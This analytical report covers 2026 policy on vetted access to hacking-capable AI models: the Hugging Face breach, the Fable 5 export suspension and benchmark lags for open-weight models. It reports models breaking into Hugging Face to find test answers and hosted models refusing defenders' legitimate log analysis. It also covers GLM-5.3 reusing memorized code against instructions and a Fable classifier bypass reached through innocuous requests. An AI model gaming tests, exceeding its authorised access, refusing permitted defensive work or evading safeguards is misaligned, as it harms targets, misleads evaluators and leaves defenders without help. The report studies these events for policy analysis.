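Hugging Face didn't name the models at first, and some early commentary treated the episode as a failure of American AI in general. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that Hugging Face's fuller account of July 27 named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". This supports the basic report of refusals, but the named models came from one developer and did not refuse everything. OpenAI separately confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact, but this doesn't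 confirm the refusals.

By Anthropic's own standards, many of the refusals were probably mistakes. When Fable 5 returned to the public after its suspension, Anthropic said its classifiers should allow harmless work such as reading logs and analyzing captured malware. But a log full of real attack commands looks much like an attack. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Vetted access is supposed to solve this problem.

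On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with the usual classifiers switched off, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Since no criminal had jailbroken a hosted model or downloaded an open one, the breach is poor evidence about which tools criminals use. It is still good evidence that a defender can face a very capable attacker while a hosted model refuses to help the defender.

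The first round of political argument took place before the disclosure. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quoted David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". His argument is persuasive for the analysis of attack logs. GLM-5.2 did the job, so the refusals hindered a defender and withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. The argument doesn't extend to tasks that only the strongest hosted models can do, such as finding flaws that every other tool has missed.

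Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that hosted models are dangerous to rely on during an attack because they may refuse to examine malicious code or flag the defender's account. He has an interest in this argument because his company depends on open models, but the practical point can be judged separately. Hugging Face's official position was more moderate. The company recommended that defenders have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

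Vetted access would probably have reduced the problem. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the breach, and Anthropic's Defense Access now explicitly covers incident response. But a company has to apply in advance. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, whereas Hugging Face completed its analysis in hours. The alternative, running a large model in-house, takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, which an AI company is far more likely to have than a school or a small hospital. An organization with neither vetted access nor its own model has to work with whatever the public classifiers allow.

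### Who is left outside

Other defenders had problems similar to Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models. Even large public bodies could be left out of the programmes at first. According to Tech Brew (2026), the forum group had Mythos Preview before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the US government responsible for protecting civilian networks.

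Small organizations have more to prove than established ones when they apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. An established security firm can support its application with a single recognized accreditation. Anthropic asks a smaller firm without one for a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with professional certificates, and recent evidence of work for a client. A new firm can skip these requirements if it has recently received public credit, in its own name, for discovering a flaw. Two experts who have just left a large company and have no such credit may have to wait a year, however good they are. These rules are a reasonable way to exclude fake companies, but they also favor firms that already have customers.

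Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, which help with confirming a flaw, but not for the higher tiers, which are meant for developing advanced exploits. The difference could be large. An executive at SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, reported that the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose this testimonial to promote the product, but if such results are at all common, a researcher working alone will struggle to compete with an approved firm looking for the same flaws.

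Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and support staff can't make exceptions. Project Glasswing began with American launch partners, and its June expansion reached just over 15 countries. A foreign team that tests its country's power grid can apply for Specialized Access, but the US government will take part in the review. Some governments may be unwilling to let the US government learn so much about their critical systems. In other countries, companies may wait longer for approval. Attackers can target software in any country without this delay.

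These drawbacks are hard to quantify. Researchers can count how many harmless requests a classifier blocks, as Wintermute and colleagues did in biology. There is no similar count of flaws that went unfixed because the person who would have found them didn't qualify for access, and developers can't easily learn about people who never applied.

### Privacy and the power to choose

To join Anthropic's programme, users must generally agree to let the company keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. Security teams give up more than most customers by agreeing, because their conversations with the model may contain unfixed security flaws, maps of internal networks and clients' passwords. A host that stores such material from many security teams also becomes an attractive target for attackers.

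Anthropic's proposed solution is a system of customer-held data, announced alongside Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. The system was not yet generally available when Anthropic opened its new tiers, so only customers with an existing exemption could join without letting the company keep their data. Anthropic also limited vetted access on Amazon's Bedrock service to these exempt customers, because Bedrock doesn't support the human review that the programme normally requires.

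Vetting also lets developers decide which of two rival firms may use the better tool. Ordinary filtering doesn't give them this power, because even a classifier that is too strict applies the same rule to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that security firms were scrambling for access because it had become a competitive advantage. Selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their most dangerous models while keeping them from the public.

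Some of the chosen partners had commercial ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Project Glasswing and also offered Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products in competition with firms that Anthropic didn't initially name. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose them for business reasons, because these companies run or protect a large share of the world's software and almost anyone would have chosen them. But Anthropic made the selection itself, and a rejected competitor could not appeal to an outside body.

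Individuals have little recourse either. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain which checks led to it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it stops honest applicants from correcting errors. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days, which helps those who lacked a document more than those the company doesn't trust.

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from the private and public sectors might be ideal for running such work in the medium term, similar to the outside bodies Shevlane had in mind. Six months later, Anthropic still ran admissions, with the US government involved only at the top. A government can check a company's judgment, but it isn't neutral in this field, because its own agencies use the same kinds of flaws to spy.

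### Widening access in stages

Supporters of vetted access reply that these exclusions are temporary. A developer can start with the organizations whose failure would harm the most people, learn how they use the model, and admit others as its safeguards improve. Anthropic's record in 2026 gives this reply considerable support.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
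| April 7 | About 50 organizations | Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | The public | Fable 5, with some high-risk security requests going to a weaker model |
| August 21 | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Security scans by Mythos 5, without direct access to the model |
| October 6 | Individuals and organizations that pass the checks | Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks, depending on the tier |

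Anthropic initially reserved a class of models for about 50 organizations. Within six months, an independent researcher with a paid plan and a photo ID could use it, at least for defensive work. Anthropic could not have opened access this widely by choosing partners one group at a time. In June, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need advanced security tools. At 150 every two months, admitting the first 100,000 would take more than a century. Large-scale vetting therefore has to use standard checks that take days, which will probably let more of the wrong people through than a close review of each partner.

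The August step is a partial solution, because people can benefit from a model without being able to instruct it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model toward harmful work. A customer who receives only a suggested repair or a security alert can do much less damage. Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside products that hospitals and utilities already use, and OpenAI has a similar programme for approved partners. A hospital could then benefit without applying for access, while its supplier goes through the vetting.

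A list of flaws can still help an attacker, so these products have to check that customers scan only code they own. The products also do only what their designers planned. A tool that suggests repairs would not have helped Hugging Face reconstruct a break-in, because staff had to ask new questions as they learned more. Open-source projects often lack the people to act on a report, however they receive it. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organizations that help these projects with repairs, but credits pay for more use of the model, not for volunteers' time.

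Staged access also starts again with each new model. In November, Daybreak Blue users had reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but had to wait for them on GPT-6.2 Astra. These users are better off than they were in the spring but still behind the approved firms. The delay is worth accepting as long as attackers are further behind. If an open-weight model gives attackers the same abilities before the next stage opens, the delay holds back only defenders.

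## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic largely decided for itself how quickly to widen access to its Mythos models. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its classifiers. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

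| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | The public | Selected Project Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | The government barred foreign nationals from both | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | The government partly relaxed the order | No customers | Approved US organizations, including their foreign staff |
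| June 30 | The government lifted the order | No customers | The same organizations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public | The same organizations, with more to follow |

### From a test to an order

Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the bypass soon after they found it. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, but added that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cited a source who said that Amazon was responding to a request from the administration.

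An Amazon spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't discuss the details. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to want Fable on sale. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

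According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 that it had 90 minutes to withdraw both models. The government cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow and that other models could produce the same results. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported the government's version, given by David Sacks, who still advised the administration. Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly issued the order after he refused.

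The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, beyond citing laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence might use. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline.

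### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic later wrote that the bypass had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The fullest outside description is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, who sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report. The researchers had used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for problems, but the researchers got similar information through what Moussouris considered ordinary defensive requests, followed by several steps of manual work.

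Moussouris argued that nobody could close the bypass without making the model worse for defenders, because a model has to find a flaw before repairing it.

Anthropic then tested weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, could find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. On this evidence the marginal risk was close to zero, since an attacker could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7, which is free to download.

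Anthropic was defending its own product, but others reached the same conclusion. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens of security professionals said in an open letter that commercial and open-weight models could reproduce the results. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

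The researchers worked with flaws they already knew about, which weaker models could also find. Mythos is most dangerous on software where every other tool has failed, and neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes a test of the bypass on such code. The comparison therefore leaves open whether the bypass worked only on easy problems or gave access to more of the model's ability than the researchers used.

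### The government's reasons

That uncertainty is the best argument for the government's position. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. If so, it matters less that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because officials were worried about the stronger model behind Fable's classifiers. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* similarly argues that if people can easily get past Fable's safeguards, the model could pose risks that would lead a government to intervene with any other technology.

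Officials also had concerns unrelated to the bypass. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but could not establish which group or how it gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass and the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, also describe a dispute over Project Glasswing. The government had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export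 controls before Fable's release.

These concerns would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A bypass of Fable's classifiers was no reason to cut off Mythos 5's vetted users, because they already had access with fewer safeguards.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quoted him as saying, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. When asked who had carried it out, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Other agencies had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

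According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, because safeguards can be the best available and still be too weak for the model they protect. But neither account comes from the center, and Anthropic and Kessler each had a reason to present its view favorably.

### Nationality as a ground for exclusion

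Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. The order therefore applied to many people living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that such a rule might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

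Nationality is much harder to check than location, because a French engineer in Boston and an American next door both connect from Boston. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended access for everyone.

Nationality would have been a poor guide to danger even if Anthropic could have checked it. Christakis notes that the order let an American criminal use the model but shut out a French or British specialist who protected a power grid. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who said export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because allies were supposed to be using the models for defense at the time.

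Christakis thinks officials restricted access by nationality because that was what their legal tool allowed, not because they wanted to exclude allies. They had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans, but no law gave them a clear and quick way to order that. Export controls could take effect at once but applied only to foreigners.

They may not apply even then. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule covers a "release" of technology, and users of a hosted model see only its answers, not its weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that access amounts to release because a rival can distill a model from its answers, but that would stretch the rule considerably. The law is clearer about weights, which Rozenshtein calls the technology itself.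 A company sued on June 23 to challenge the order, partly on this ground, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

When access was partially restored on June 26, it no longer depended on nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick allowed a list of named organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Lutnick could change the list at any time. This was vetted access, except that the Commerce Department made the final decision on whom to admit.

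### Whether the classifiers failed

The classifiers let through answers they were meant to block. Anthropic classes this as a minor jailbreak because the answers fell within its safety margin, which by that standard worked as intended.

Better evidence of the classifiers' weakness comes from before the launch. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's own safety document for Fable 5, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but officials who knew of AISI's result had reason to doubt that the classifiers would withstand a foreign intelligence service for long.

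The case provides little evidence of how well Anthropic can meet its aim of catching and repairing bypasses before they do much harm. A partner told Anthropic about this bypass, so Anthropic's monitoring did not have to find it. The repair was ready in less than three weeks, but the model was offline for nearly all of that time, and Anthropic had at first seen no urgent need for a repair.

### Whether the order was proportionate

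The suspension had drawbacks. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Defenders of critical software lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and many foreign partners were still waiting for it when the government lifted the order.

The order did not affect two older hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so attackers kept access to them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with questionable skills who used both to break into at least 14 companies. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

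The government could reply that it had to act before it knew how serious the bypass was, because it could lift a suspension but not undo a successful attack. This would have justified a short pause while experts checked Amazon's report. They might not have needed long, because by that evening Anthropic had confirmed that other models had the abilities in the report, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CNAS recommends a standing process in which officials would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other models and grade its severity. They could then choose a response, from a simple repair to identity checks or, for the worst cases, an end to public access.

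Lutnick's order had no end date and set no conditions that Anthropic could meet to have it lifted. It also singled out a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court, which led critics to suspect retaliation. Sacks denied any connection. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI had also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone, although they did not order OpenAI to act as they had Anthropic.

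On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the bypass. Proof that a Chinese group had used Mythos could justify temporarily cutting off that model, but it would not explain the ban on Fable.

### Whether pressure produced better classifiers

Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 with a retrained classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government could claim this as a success, because Anthropic considered the bypass minor and would probably not have responded so strictly without the order.

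But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sent them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic published a figure for the blocked technique but none for the increase in false positives, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier had become more accurate or only stricter. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that the repair had slowed defenders, as she had predicted, and that every American developer was now under pressure to block too much for fear of a similar order. In September, Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, which was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

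The pressure may have had more effect on Anthropic's procedures. The company promised to give the government early access to its safeguards as well as its models, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to have a team watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. These measures could shorten the time between discovering a jailbreak and fixing it, which matters more than the success rate against one known technique. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

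The same threat could make people less willing to report problems. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that the order might discourage developers from being open with the government. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about a flaw, and the product became unavailable within days, so the next company to find a bypass in a partner's model may hesitate to report it.

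### GLM-5.2 during the suspension

While Fable 5 was offline, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face turned to in July. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, GLM-5.2 drew praise in Silicon Valley for matching models such as Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks. Uren cited the progress of open-weight models as a reason to stop relying on export bans and strict safeguards and focus on securing computer systems instead.

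The release of GLM-5.2 shows that an order to one American company doesn't stop foreign developers from publishing capable models. Users who lost Fable had an alternative that no American official could withdraw. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by the former export-control official William Reinsch, warns that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to foreign products and foreign companies to develop them, as happened with satellites and encryption. But the suspension can't have prompted GLM-5.2's development, because developers need much longer than a week or two to build such a model.

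GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.8, which was weaker than Fable and stayed on sale throughout the suspension. GLM-5.2 therefore did not replace Fable, and its release does not show that withholding Fable was pointless. It did give attackers a model roughly as capable as Opus 4.8 that they could run without a host's safeguards.

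## How soon open-weight models match restricted ones, and what has followed

GLM-5.2 was weaker at hacking than the comparison with Opus 4.8 suggests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 38.1% on ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, in which models try to write exploits for the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

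The lag between a closed model and the first open-weight model to match it roughly measures how much time a developer gains by withholding weights. Once the open-weight model is out, attackers can get the same ability without passing anyone's checks. Defenders can use the time before then to repair software, so a two-year lag would help them a great deal and a two-week lag hardly at all.

### How testers measure the lag

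Testers give the same tasks to open-weight and closed models. They take the closed models that were the best when released and find the newest one that the open-weight model equals or beats. The lag is the number of months between the two release dates. Suppose the best closed models released in January, March and May scored 30, 40 and 70, and an open-weight model comes out in July. If it scores 41, it matches the March model and the lag is four months. If it scores 69, it is far more capable but the lag is still four months, whereas a score of 70 would cut the lag to two.

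The figure also measures the lag only on the day an open-weight model is released. If no better open-weight model comes out for another three months, a four-month lag grows to seven.

UK AISI used two kinds of test for the estimate it published in July 2026. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. Eighteen were suitable for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

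The second kind of test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

The published range of 4 to 7 months combines these results, with less weight on the network tests. UK AISI has only a few of those tests and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have no staff to notice an intruder and respond. UK AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, as a determined attacker would, so the true lag is probably a little shorter. It had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between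 January and September 2025.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's estimates, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking as of October 16. Epoch used different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, than in July, so the longer lag doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models have fallen further behind. Estimates of the lag in general ability also vary. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, used another general index and got 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, down from almost ten months for a DeepSeek model released in December 2024.

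| Tester | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking tests combined | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Several hacking tests combined | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | The best at each time since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
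| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 months |

CAISI's figures suggest that open-weight models lag further behind in general ability than in hacking, while Epoch's suggest the opposite.

Easy tests hide gaps between strong models, which is one reason for the differences. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar at first because both scored near the maximum on many of the tests then in use. Harder tests later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. UK AISI's set of 70 tasks may not separate the best models very well either, since only eight are at the expert level.

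Which closed model counts as the one to match also depends on the skill tested. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 70.5% to 65.6% on puzzles from security competitions, but lost by 40.7% to 57.2% on ExploitBench. The exploit tests are more relevant to a decision about withholding a model like Mythos, because Anthropic withheld it mainly for its ability to write exploits.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

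UK AISI warned in July that its results didn't show how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large gains in April. In May, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had predicted in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. The first serious candidate appeared less than three months after that prediction.

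Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. The company considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and only selected security partners could use the model during that time. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

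Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy.

Z.ai released the weights in late August under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organizations must register to use the models best at writing exploits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had responded on August 17 by publicly warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best.

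Z.ai justified publishing the weights by arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to the customers of a few companies. It had some evidence that the model helps them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai had published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. But Z.ai could have searched those projects without publishing the weights, much as Anthropic's partners searched their own.

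The delay gave Z.ai time to run tests and a few partners time to prepare. It was too short for much else, since volunteers who maintain a program may need longer than two weeks to fix a difficult flaw, and users then have to install the update.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos

On September 17, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Anthropic noted in its own assessment twelve days later. Anthropic's researchers counted how often models produced a working browser exploit. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), compared with 56 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough that chance could explain it.

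The scores on ExploitBench are consistent with this result, although they come from more than one tester and may not be strictly comparable.

| Model | Who could use it in September 2026 | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anyone, as a hosted model | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone, as a hosted model | 40.7% | CAISI |
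| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, by download | 54.4% | eWeek |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted organizations | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organizations | 78.0% | eWeek |

CAISI tested the American models without their classifiers, so the public would have got less from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 than the table suggests.

By this measure, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April kept comparable exploit-writing ability from the public for about 20 weeks. That is shorter than Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 months, which combines several tests. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work, so the model may have been better at writing exploits than at other hacking tasks.

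By then, Anthropic had a better model, Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks in six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130. Vetted users therefore still had an advantage over attackers who used GLM-5.3. If the lag stays at 6 to 7 months, an open-weight model will match Mythos 5 in December 2026 or January 2027. Z.ai's founder similarly forecast in June that open weights as capable as Fable would arrive before the first quarter of 2027, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*.

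Two independent testers also found that GLM-5.3 was a clear advance. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI safety institute had found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing exploits. The security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with many dependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

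Irregular also found a reason to doubt some of the scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on the original code, memorized in training. Sometimes this provided an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed a flaw the model had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular instructed it not to. Closed models use memorized code too, so this doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between models. But a test based on code that models may have memorized could exaggerate how well any of them would do against a company's private software.

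### Safeguards that users can remove

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 requests that stated a harmful purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build an exploit and stated no harmful purpose. An attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the reason for asking.

CAISI and UK AISI found the same weakness in Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 in their preliminary hacking tests in July. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack simulated targets.

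GLM-5.3 was no harder to misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from the comparison. Irregular, which had no such stake in the result, found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its 13 attacks.

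All these testers left the model's own refusal training in place. CAISI notes that its figures are therefore a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the model can remove the refusals. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026), in an AI-written summary of a news report, said that copies of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards were circulating online by the end of September.

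In November, the news site Transformer counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. People who lack the skill to remove refusals can therefore easily find a model without them. The count doesn't measure how many people use these models or for what, and many legitimate users also dislike refusals. Most of the danger probably comes from a few of the models, because removing refusals from a weak model doesn't make it good at hacking.

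### Attacks on Firefox from published fixes

An experiment at Epoch AI provides evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do against real, current software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when users receive it. Open-source developers work in public, so attackers can often see the fix first and work out which flaw it repairs.

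The researchers acted as an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources and used only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, even if the visitor didn't click on anything. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest successful attack took 12 hours.

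Computing for each successful attack cost about $1,000, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment. An attacker who spent $100,000 on preparation and then $1,000 on each of Firefox's weekly updates for a year would spend $152,000, or about $2,900 per update. That total is far more than the $30,000 available to the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example, but a criminal group that earns millions could easily afford it.

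Memorized code can't explain these results, because the fixes were new. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which repaired it on October 27. Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make similar attacks harder.

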